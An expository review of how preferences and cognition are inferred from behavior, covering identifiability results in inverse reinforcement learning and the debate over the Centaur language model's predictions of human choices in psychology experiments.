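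Users of an "as if" model still have to find out where its predictions fail. Brandstätter and colleagues describe an experiment by Birnbaum in which people chose between two urns of 100 marbles. One urn had 85 marbles worth $100 and 15 worth $50, and the other had 95 worth $100 and 5 worth $7. Only 20% of people chose the second urn. Birnbaum then split some of the prizes between two colors of marble, so that, for example, the 15 marbles worth $50 became 10 white and 5 blue. This left the chance of winning each amount unchanged, so cumulative prospect theory gives each urn the same value as before, but 63% now chose the second urn.

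## One record of choices, many possible goals

Prospect theory combines a claim about how much people value different amounts of money with a claim about how they turn those values into a choice. AI researchers who want to learn people's goals face the same two unknowns. Their main method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a system learns to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell argued in 2000 that this could help model how people and animals learn, and could supply a reward for an artificial agent to pursue. An agent that knows a person's goal can look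 for another way to work when a road closes, which an agent that has only copied the person's route can't do.

To infer rewards from actions, researchers have to assume a planner, a procedure that turns rewards into actions. Some assume a perfect planner, which always takes the best action. Others assume a noisily rational one, which applies the softmax rule to the long-run value of each action and so takes better actions more often. A wrong assumption can badly distort the inferred reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes the student overvalues immediate rewards might infer that the student loves long nights of writing.

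A reward function inferred this way is the observer's description of the behavior, and it need not correspond to an internal goal.

### Three accounts of a left turn

An observer who assumes nothing about the planner must infer both the planner and the reward from behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is impossible, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, because any reward function fits the behavior when combined with a suitable planner.

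Take a person who walks home every evening and always takes the left path at a fork. Three planners explain this equally well:

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|
| takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| goes left whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

The person succeeds perfectly in the first row, fails perfectly in the second, and has no preferences in the third. The same construction works for any policy, however complicated. We can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person would do in each situation and 0 to everything else, flip the signs of those rewards, or write the whole policy into the planner.

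Unlike these accounts, a neighbor's explanation might be that the person wants to get home quickly and thinks the left path takes 20 minutes and the right one 25, when the reverse is true. But a person who wanted to get home as late as possible, held the same false belief, and always chose the option that looked worst for that goal would also go left.

All five accounts predict the same walk every evening, but they imply different kinds of help. If the neighbor is correct, the person would be grateful to hear that the right path is quicker. The twin would want to stay on the left path, which is slower. An assistant who believed the first row would keep the left path clear of snow and never mention the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the behavior makes its loss at least half the worst possible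 loss.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help here to prefer simpler theories, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the same data. They measure complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing.

Suppose the neighbor's account takes 10,000 bits to write down. Applying its planner to its reward produces the person's policy, so a program for the policy needs only, say, 50 more bits. Another 50 bits might turn that program into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. The odd accounts therefore need at most about 10,100 bits, and far fewer if the policy has a shorter program of its own. The twin of the neighbor's account adds little more than two minus signs to the original.

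The argument depends on the programming language. In a specially designed language, the neighbor's account could be the single symbol 0 and every other account could be very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which conversions like those above are short. This restriction seems fair, since negating a number or finding the largest of several takes very little code in any ordinary language.

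A bigger difficulty is that even a short conversion can greatly change an account's probability. The usual preference for simplicity halves that probability for each extra bit. If the neighbor's account were 100 bits shorter than its rivals, it would be far more probable than any of them, and even ten extra bits for the minus signs would make the twin about a thousand times less likely. The proof shows only that the odd accounts are close to the shortest in length. To conclude that they are more probable than the sensible accounts, one must also believe that the sensible accounts are much longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture.

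They argue that a sensible account must say how much of each choice is preference and how much is bias. In one experiment, people offered more for goods after thinking of a high number taken from their social security number, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to quantify each such effect. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. American and Indian participants explained the same behavior differently, and people give conflicting answers about which choices between gambles are rational. If these judgments don't follow from the behavior, an account that includes them must contain extra information.

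This is plausible but not conclusive. Some researchers hope to explain many biases as the best use of limited computing power, and that explanation might yield a short theory of human planning. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice. Even if it worked, the shortest program for the person's policy might run that same theory. A "planner that ignores rewards" would then contain a calculation of how to get home early, and only its label would be wrong. Researchers might find the right program by looking for the simplest one, but still not know which part of it to call the goal.

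Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the odd accounts. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three rows of the table, but a combination of two odd accounts, one used in half of all situations and the other in the rest, could still meet this requirement.

### What follows for imitation

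The theorem is about what an observer can infer from behavior. It does not imply that training a system to imitate people will give it an alien goal. All the competing accounts describe the same policy, which covers every situation. A system that reproduced it completely would go left whenever the person would, no matter how anyone described its goal. An alien goal can change what an imitation-trained system does only if the system differs from the person somewhere, which depends on the gaps in its training data and how the training procedure tends to fill them. The argument about simplicity also doesn't carry over directly, because developers don't train neural networks by searching for the shortest program.

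The theorem matters more for a system that infers a reward and then tries to maximize it. Like the assistant with the snow shovel, such a system will act on its inference in ways the person never did.

The theorem also doesn't make goals unknowable. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds four tens. That is very unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so she stays in the hand and the cards decide it. Two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand could explain her call. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and expect to lose.

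Suppose that Alice's choice comes from a short program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the program would know her goal, as long as its variables meant what their names suggested. The variables in a brain or a neural network have no names, so researchers would first have to work out what the internal signals represent.

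Experiments on behavior can also help if the experimenter is willing to assume something about the person or animal. Outcome devaluation relies on the assumption that a rat values a food less after the food has made it ill. Someone could reject this assumption and defend an odd account in which the rat's planner ignores rewards and has the response built in. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and largely agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions and see finding the smallest useful set as the natural next step.

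### Changing the environment

The usual assumption is that the planner is noisily rational, with a known level of noise. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what remains uncertain in that case. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, the reward functions that fit it are exactly those of the form

reward(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next situation)

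λ is the noise level, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The function v gives the long-run value of being in each situation, and behavior in one environment does not constrain it at all. With ten situations and four actions in each, there are 40 rewards to find. The choice probabilities supply only 30 independent numbers, because the four in each situation must add up to 1. Ten numbers remain free, one for each situation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous situations and actions.

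A choice reveals only the combined appeal of an action and where it leads. Suppose the left path now leads to a bakery and the right one to a park, and the person goes left on 88% of evenings. With λ set to 1, the log-odds are 2, so the left option is better by 2 points. The advantage could come from the path, the bakery, or both. Then roadworks swap the destinations, and the person goes left half the time, which gives log-odds of 0. The left path's advantage plus the bakery's is 2, and the left path's minus the bakery's is 0, so each is worth 1 point. The snack experiment also used new pairings to separate the appeal of an action from that of its outcome.

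Cao and colleagues proved more generally that an observer can recover someone's reward if that person acts on it in two environments that differ enough, or with two sufficiently different discount factors. The recovered reward may be off by a constant added everywhere, but this doesn't affect choices. When the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can become large errors in the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that if the observer can choose the environments, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations.

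Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) turned this into a practical method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm tries each available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations where they would be most informative. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments. Like Cao and colleagues, they assume a planner with a known noise level. If the demonstrator performs worse than this planner, the guaranteed accuracy worsens in proportion to the shortfall.

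Observing someone in new environments doesn't help identify their goal when the planner, the process that turns goals into choices, is completely unknown. Someone who maximizes a reward and someone who minimizes its negative make the same choices in every environment, so their choices can't show which of the two they are doing.

### When the planner is slightly wrong

No one has an exact model of the human planner. Researchers still disagree about how far people plan in the two-step task and whether they multiply amounts by probabilities when choosing between gambles. So it matters how wrong an assumed planner can be before the inferred reward becomes useless.

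Some errors about how a person plans are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who assumes noisy rationality but gets the noise level wrong will still rank all policies correctly in that environment. Even if the person's real planner is of another kind, the inferred reward will favor the right actions as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. The walker who is mistaken about the two paths does not meet this condition, nor would anyone with a strong enough systematic bias. An observer who assumes a perfect planner has no such guarantee.

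In that paper, Skalse and Abate supposed that a slightly wrong discount factor would lead to a roughly correct reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that this isn't guaranteed. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies the same way. However small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one, which they consider very large. The same is true of small errors about where actions lead.

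In the bakery example, suppose the person's discount factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. The observer's reward function might include a bonus of 890 for entering the bakery and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.89, the penalty counts as 890, so the two cancel and the fit is unaffected. At the person's real discount factor, the penalty counts as 900, and the bakery seems 10 points worse than it is. If the real rewards are around 1 point, this error will outweigh them. A smaller error in the discount factor can have the same effect if the bonus and penalty are larger.

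Few researchers would find a reward function plausible if its huge bonuses and penalties happened to cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that considering only some kinds of reward function might avoid some of these failures, if the true one isn't excluded. Their result is about the worst case and doesn't show that typical errors are this large. But estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, and even a tiny mistake about discounting can produce the worst case.

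A bias can even help an observer who knows about it infer what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a map on which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so their path doesn't show which one they prefer, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

### Learning the planner from data

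Another approach is to learn people's biases along with their rewards. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people moving around small grid worlds. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, or tempted by nearby rewards. Each type also had a noisy version. They used a neural network to model how these people planned, then measured how much true reward an agent would earn by planning optimally for the inferred reward, and how well the network predicted moves after the walls had shifted.

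| What the researchers assumed | True reward earned, all simulated people | Moves predicted, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|
| planning is perfect | 67% | 61% |
| planning is noisily rational | 80% | 60% |
| learned planner, with some rewards known | 90% | 62% |
| learned planner, starting from near-perfect planning | 86% | 64% |
| learned planner, no starting assumption | 3% | 72% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only when the network had one of two kinds of help. In one version, the researchers gave it the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. In another, they first trained it to imitate a perfect planner and then let it adjust. The version without either kind of help predicted moves best, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. It also predicted best for simulated people with biases, such as those tempted by nearby rewards.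 Anyone choosing between these systems by how well they predicted moves would have picked the one that had learned least about what the people wanted.

The neural planner was itself a weakness. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm inferred rewards worth 98% of the maximum, compared with 87% for the neural planner that had learned from known rewards. The simulated people also had one fixed bias each, whereas real people may use different shortcuts for different tasks.

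Later work has mostly looked for better assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also starts from tasks with known rewards, but trains a model to infer rewards directly from behavior. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning what they like, under weaker assumptions than noisy rationality. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts studied language models, which researchers can instruct to have particular preferences. They gave the models 24 profiles, had them play three games about cooperation, and inferred both their preferences and their flaws from a fixed list of possible flaws, such as looking only one step ahead or repeating the last action. The inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions, and a model of behavior fitted to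 one game helped predict choices in the others. Standard tests of preference did not consistently predict how the models played.

Biases in how people see results can also be impossible to detect from their choices. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) considered an observer who sees which slot machines a person plays but not what they pay. Suppose two machines pay out on 50% and 25% of plays, and the person overlooks a fifth of all wins. They will play exactly like an attentive person whose machines pay out 40% and 20% of the time, so the observer could never tell the two people apart by watching.

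Interfering with the outcomes can reveal some other biases. If the observer secretly makes one machine stop paying, an attentive person soon gives up on it, while someone with a strong confirmation bias may explain away the losses and keep playing. In simulations, 16 forced losses in a row were enough to separate the two types fairly reliably. This would not expose the person who overlooks wins, because they see losses as anyone else does. Biechy and colleagues warn that so many forced losses would be far too disruptive for real users, and that researchers should never fabricate outcomes for them.

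## Centaur, a language model trained to predict people in experiments

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what people want from what they do. Centaur is instead a language model trained to predict what people in psychology experiments will do next. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a step toward a unified theory of the mind. Most cognitive models cover one kind of task, while Centaur can make predictions for any experiment that can be described in words. It predicts people unusually well, but researchers have since disputed what it uses to do so and how it behaves when it isn't given a person's previous choices.

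### Ten million choices written as text

Centaur's training data, called Psych-101, come from 160 experiments on gambling, memory, categorization, planning and other topics. Binz and colleagues rewrote each participant's session as a transcript in plain English. Each transcript gives the instructions, then goes through the trials in order, with the options, the key the person pressed and any feedback. The transcripts record 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people.

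The developers started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and kept those parameters fixed. They added small trainable parts called low-rank adapters. At many points, the model multiplies an input X by a large table of weights, W, and an adapter adds a correction to the result:

output = XW + αXL₁L₂

L₁ has only eight columns and L₂ only eight rows. α sets the size of the correction. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together hold 131,072. All the adapters together added 0.15% to the model's parameters. Training adjusted them to make people's recorded key presses as likely as possible, and the model's predictions of the rest of the transcript did not count toward the training objective. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

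Nearly all of Centaur's machinery therefore comes from a model trained to predict general text. The new training rewarded correct predictions regardless of how the model produced them.

### Predicting new people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. These included the two-step task with the magic-carpet story, since Psych-101 contains only the spaceship version, and a gambling task with three slot machines, since Psych-101 has tasks with two machines or more than three but none with exactly three. The most distant test used logical reasoning problems based on a law school entrance exam. The scores are average log losses, so lower is better:

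| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| new people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| two-step task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

In the first row, Centaur gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. It beat the cognitive model in all but one of the experiments for which the developers had built such a model.

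These comparisons favor Centaur somewhat. Each cognitive model had a single set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could adapt to each person's history. Psychologists normally fit such models to each person. For the new tasks, the cognitive models also had to use parameters from the most similar experiment in Psych-101. With three slot machines, the cognitive model scored 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 for guessing. A psychologist studying that task would have refitted the model.

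The comparison with Llama is fairer because the two models differ only in the extra training. Centaur also beat Llama on five of six further tasks, including moral dilemmas and economic games. On the sixth, which required long sequences of decisions, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Centaur's developers (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a larger collection of about 26 million responses from 208,021 people, and tested Centaur on it. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better than Llama did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). The training that turns language models into assistants had the opposite effect. Models trained to follow instructions predicted people worse than the models they came from, by 0.11 standard deviations on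 average, and models trained to reason step by step did worse by 0.14. So not just any additional training would have produced Centaur's improvement.

How well the accuracy carries over to new experiments depends on the underlying model. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. Size made little difference to predictions for new people in familiar experiments. Eight closely comparable models scored between 0.51 and 0.54, and the researchers' own reproduction of Centaur scored 0.52. On 18 experiments from Psych-201 that the models hadn't trained on, the same eight ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and the larger ones did better. On familiar experiments, all 14 models beat the best model without the extra training, but only three did so on the new ones. Testing only on new people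 in familiar experiments would have made the small models look almost as good as the large ones.

### How much comes from earlier choices

Centaur's developers found that some of its accuracy comes from seeing a person's earlier choices. They estimated a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how inconsistently people answer, for two kinds of experiment. One was the dataset of about 13,000 gambling problems, and the other asked people to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Centaur scored well above the ceiling in both. This is possible because the ceiling treats each choice as separate from the others, while Centaur could also use the earlier ones. When the developers withheld that history, Centaur only matched the cognitive models, at roughly half the estimated ceiling.

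In these two experiments, Centaur's advantage over existing theories came from the history of the participant's earlier choices. Relying on that history can be reasonable, because someone who has turned down ten risky gambles will probably turn down the next one, and a good theory of the person should reflect that. But the history also contains patterns that have little to do with the task, such as a tendency to press the same key twice or to alternate.

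In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) gave Centaur either the choice history or the task description without the other. It still beat the cognitive models in some experiments without the task description, and did poorly in other tasks without the history. They concluded that much of its advantage comes from regularities in the order of people's choices, and that it may be insensitive to the tasks themselves.

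Centaur might have inferred the missing task from the text that remained. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, therefore made larger changes to the text for the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions in one condition and everything except the person's key presses in another. In a third, they kept the record of the trials but replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". A model that followed this order would predict only J and fit people's choices very badly.

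Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when its instructions were removed or replaced with false ones. It beat them on two of the four when it had only the list of keys. It predicted best with the true instructions, so it uses them to some extent. Liu and Ding nevertheless conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the tasks and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The result from the list of keys is good evidence that a shortcut exists, because a list of keys contains no information about gardens or slot machines. The result from the false instruction is harder to interpret, because Centaur's task is to predict a person, and the transcript showed that person pressing other keys despite the order to press J. A human reader who had to guess the next key would also learn to disregard the order. The first few trials would be more revealing, because the transcript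 then contains little evidence about how the person responds.

### What the small models used

These two critiques covered only four experiments each. Oh and Gobet ran a broader version on 27 experiments with eight of their small models. They removed the information from the transcripts in stages and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

retention = (guessing score − score with reduced transcript) / (guessing score − score with full transcript)

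| What the transcript contained | Average retention |
|---|---|
| everything | 1.00 |
| everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| choices, with placeholders for what the person saw and was told | −0.12 |
| choices only | −0.26 |

In the last two conditions, the models also received a minimal statement of the available keys. The placeholders preserved the layout of each trial but replaced its content with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points". With two options, guessing scores 0.69. If a model scores 0.40 with the full transcript, then at the average retentions it would score about 0.45 without the instructions and 0.73 with the placeholders.

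Removing the instructions therefore reduced accuracy only a little, as Liu and Ding had found. Removing the content of the stimuli and feedback accounted for about three quarters of the total decline. Oh and Gobet conclude that the choice history can't explain the models' accuracy in general, even though Xie and Zhu's finding holds for the two tasks they examined, which have strong sequential patterns.

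This is the best evidence that models like Centaur respond to what participants saw and were told, but part of the decline reflects unfamiliar text. A model with no useful information could score zero by giving every option the same probability. These models scored below zero because they made misleading predictions from a kind of transcript they had never trained on. The figures therefore don't measure how well a model trained only on choice histories could predict people. Oh and Gobet also tested smaller relatives of Centaur rather than Centaur itself.

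They also tested whether the models' predictions depend on the order of trials only when they should. In one experiment, people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The sets were unrelated, so shuffling the earlier trials should not change a prediction, and it hardly did. In the experiment on smaller and larger rewards, each offer depended on the previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. A model that always relied on the order of choices would have failed the first test, but a model could pass both by learning from Psych-101 which kinds of transcript have an informative order. The results therefore don't show how the models make predictions within a task.

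### Centaur playing by itself

All of these scores measure predictions based on a person's real history. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur in three experiments by letting it continue from its own choices.

In the horizon task, participants choose between two slot machines and have either one free choice or six. With six, trying the less familiar machine can be worthwhile because participants can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, and the two explored to a similar degree. In the two-step task, Centaur's runs covered the same range as people's behavior, from habit to planning, including mixtures of the two.

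Participants in the third experiment predicted another player's moves in economic games. The other player was either a person or an artificial agent whose behavior had matching statistics. Taking the participant's role, Centaur was right 64% of the time about people and 35% of the time about artificial agents. The original participants had shown the same pattern, so the result mainly shows that Centaur reproduces a human difficulty. The developers offer it as evidence that Centaur fails to predict non-human behavior, but in a later test by Centaur's critics, the model predicted the choices of a simulated Rescorla–Wagner learner better than Llama did.

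Those critics were Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. AlphaFold is a program that predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. The critics argue that a simulated participant could likewise be useful with the wrong mechanism, as long as it behaved realistically. They tested Centaur's behavior on three tasks.

The simplest task had two slot machines, one paying on 80% of plays and the other on 20%, and these rates swapped after 50 trials. People and animals usually change machines within several trials of such a swap. Centaur's simulated runs showed only a weak shift on average. In some runs it stayed with the original machine to the end, and in others it switched between the two seemingly at random. Llama had predicted the choices less well than Centaur but produced a more realistic reversal. The data for this task came from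 the Rescorla–Wagner learner, not from people, so the comparison with human behavior is indirect. Still, people don't ordinarily stay with a machine to the end after its payouts collapse, and Psych-101 had included a similar task with several reversals.

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on human data from the horizon task, where it predicted people's choices about as well as a Rescorla–Wagner model did. But when Centaur made its own choices, it behaved the same whether it had one free choice or six, and its share of good choices did not rise over the six as people's did. This is hard to reconcile with the developers' simulation of the same task, in which Centaur's exploration was human-like. The developers compared total points and a fitted measure of exploration, whereas Namazova and colleagues compared the proportion of good choices at each step. Different sequences of choices can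 produce similar average earnings, but that wouldn't explain the developers' exploration result.

The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Psych-101. Participants match cards by color, shape or number without being told which, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people did. It kept using rules that had just failed and abandoned rules that had just worked. A cognitive model with four parameters predicted people better than Centaur and behaved more like them. It did better even with the same parameters for all participants, so this comparison doesn't have the weakness of the developers' own comparison.

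A reliance on choice history might explain why some runs got stuck. Like a model that only repeats the last choice, Centaur may predict well because it is given the person's real choices before each prediction. When it plays alone, it has only its own choices to go on, so choosing one machine fifty times could make it more likely to choose that machine again, whatever the machine now pays. Namazova and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would not account for the runs that wandered.

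The failures are breakdowns in the sense used earlier. Nothing in these or the other tests in this dispute suggests that Centaur was skillfully pursuing some outcome other than points. A test for an internal goal would have to change the value of an outcome, perhaps by announcing halfway through that points from one machine no longer count. Even if Centaur immediately switched to the other machine, the result would be ambiguous, because it might have represented the points as an outcome to obtain or predicted that a person who read the announcement would switch.

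### Brain scans and the two-step task

Binz and colleagues also looked for human-like processing inside Centaur. They used brain scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task. They gave Centaur transcripts of the same task and recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers at each layer, for every choice and every piece of feedback. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the activity of each brain region from those numbers, using two blocks of scanning to fit it and a third to test it.

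Centaur's internal activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, and both did much better than the variables of a conventional cognitive model. The correlation between predicted and actual brain activity peaked at about 0.37 for Centaur. The improvement extended to the accumbens, where earlier work had found signals of reward prediction error. Since Centaur had trained only on choices, the developers saw this as a sign that imitating behavior had brought its internal representations closer to the brain's.

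This evidence is weak. Centaur's predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants had pressed the buttons with their right hands. As the developers note, this may simply reflect Centaur's skill at predicting which button a person would press. Similarly, any system that keeps track of whether the last trial was rewarded could help predict activity in a region that responds to reward. A linear formula can find such information in a network even if the network reaches its choices by steps quite different from a person's. The conventional model also supplied the formula with only a few variables, whereas a language model supplies thousands of numbers.

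A second comparison used scans of five people who each read 1,000 sentences. Centaur predicted activity in the brain's language areas slightly better than Llama did, with a correlation 0.007 higher. The difference was barely significant with all layers combined and not significant in any single layer. The comparison mainly shows that the new training did not damage Llama's existing match to brain activity.

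In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue that neither Centaur's scores nor its resemblance to brain activity is evidence of human-like mechanisms. They tried to match Centaur's results on the two-step task with five general-purpose language models that had no training on Psych-101. These models scored between 0.54 and 0.58 (lower is better), fairly close to Centaur's 0.51 and better than the cognitive model's 0.61. The researchers reason that if general-purpose models can do this well, a good score is weak evidence that a model shares the human mechanism.

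The principle is right, but this experiment gives it little support. The researchers gave the models a file showing, for each trial, where each spaceship would fly and which aliens would hand over treasure, information no participant had. When they removed the current trial's rewards from the file and retested two of the models, the log losses rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as guessing. They also had to estimate the models' probabilities by asking for each choice 150 times, while Centaur's score came directly from its probabilities.

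Da Pelo and colleagues' brain comparison has a similar problem. They gave the models an example list of activity in 14 brain regions and asked for a similar list at each choice. The lists correlated with real scans at 0.86 to 0.93, but a model could score this well largely by copying the example, because some regions are consistently more active than others. Centaur's figure of 0.37 measures how well the formula follows changes within a region from one moment to the next, which is harder to do. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures aren't comparable, but their result does show that a high correlation across regions is easy to get.

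Da Pelo and colleagues also scored Centaur against a list of mechanisms that theories of human learning require for the two-step task. They concluded that Centaur can retain information between a choice and its outcome, but lacks the limits of human memory, the gradual updating of stored values, and an explicit calculation that combines the odds of reaching each destination with its value. The difference in memory is real, since Centaur can draw on a transcript of roughly 32,000 tokens, while people can keep only a few items in mind. The other two judgments are less certain. Centaur's parameters stay fixed during a task, but its internal activity changes with every trial, and a network can in principle use that activity to store and update values. Da Pelo and colleagues relied on Centaur's general design to infer what it lacked, and did not examine its internal activity for such calculations.

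### A predictor without a theory

Other critics think even perfect predictions would leave out what psychologists want to know. Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that nobody has tested Centaur severely on the effects that distinguish psychological theories. They add that it lacks basic human limits and behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions or simple changes to an experiment. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a unified model of behavior without cognition, which could in principle fit data from any source, human or not. Roberts and Pashler made the same complaint about flexible theories, and the successful predictions of the Rescorla–Wagner learner support it.

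Supporters of such models often concede much of this. Oh and Gobet say that their models propose no mechanism for how people make choices. They recommend using the models to estimate noise ceilings. If a psychological theory predicts a set of choices much less accurately than the language model does, the choices contain some regularity that the theory has missed.

Binz and colleagues had already tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products using the ratings of four experts, some more reliable than others. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, read the transcripts and suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule fitted better than the three theories in the original study but much worse than Centaur. It scored 182 on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, and Centaur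 scored 73. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not. In all of them, people had gone against the majority and followed a more reliable expert. When they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, the score improved to 72.

The new rule is easy to understand and Centaur helped to find it, but the researchers used the same people's choices to revise the rule and to score it. A stricter test came in September 2026 from a team that included some of Centaur's developers and one of the critics who had run Centaur on its own choices. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether theories developed entirely on Centaur's simulated choices would hold for people.

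The researchers used a system in which language models automate the work of a research team. The system starts with two rival theories and designs experiments on which their predictions differ. Centaur then provides the responses in place of human participants. The system judges which theory did better, rewrites the other and repeats the cycle. The researchers ran 25 cycles on a task much like the one with the expert ratings, but with numerical ratings instead of positive or negative ones. One starting theory was that people choose based on the most reliable rating on which the products differ. The other was that people count how many ratings favor each product.

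One of the final theories combined parts of older ones. Under this theory, people consider the ratings from the most to the least reliable and stop if one difference stands out from the rest. If none does, they add up all the differences, giving more weight to the more reliable ratings.

The researchers then compared the theories with human choices from ten experiments that had not been used in the search. For each pair of products, they squared the difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing the second product, then averaged the results. The two new theories had errors of 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the starting theories. The better new theory was therefore typically off by about 14 percentage points, and the better starting theory by about 33. Theories that the same system had developed from these ten human experiments did only slightly better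 than the better new theory, with errors of 0.018.

So Centaur's simulated choices can lead researchers to theories that work for people, though it is less clear how much the new theories' success depended on Centaur. Both starting theories ignore the size of the differences between ratings, so they were easy to beat on a task with numerical ratings. The language models that wrote the new theories could also draw on the psychological literature. Running the same search with a worse simulator would show how much Centaur's choices contributed.

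Jagadish and colleagues explain how a flawed simulator could be good enough. The system uses the simulated choices mainly to decide which of two theories is closer to people's real choices, and it can decide correctly even if the simulated percentages are wrong. Suppose one theory predicts that 80% of people will choose a product and the other predicts 40%. If the true figure is 75% and Centaur produces 65%, the system still correctly chooses the first theory. But if the theories predict 75% and 68%, the same error leads the system to choose the second, even though the first is exactly right.

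The task also avoided Centaur's known weaknesses. It resembled an experiment in Psych-101, participants received no feedback, and each choice was independent of the last, so runs could not get stuck as they had with the slot machines. Jagadish and colleagues suggest using Centaur for the early rounds of a search and switching to human participants once the remaining theories make similar predictions or the experiments differ too much from those in Centaur's training data.

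## Artificial learners whose correct mechanism is known

The disputes over the two-step task and Centaur are hard to settle because no one knows for certain how people make these choices. With artificial learners, researchers can generate the training data from a rule they wrote, or build a task with one intended goal, and then check what the learner learned.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems under Newton's laws and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems that were not in its training data.

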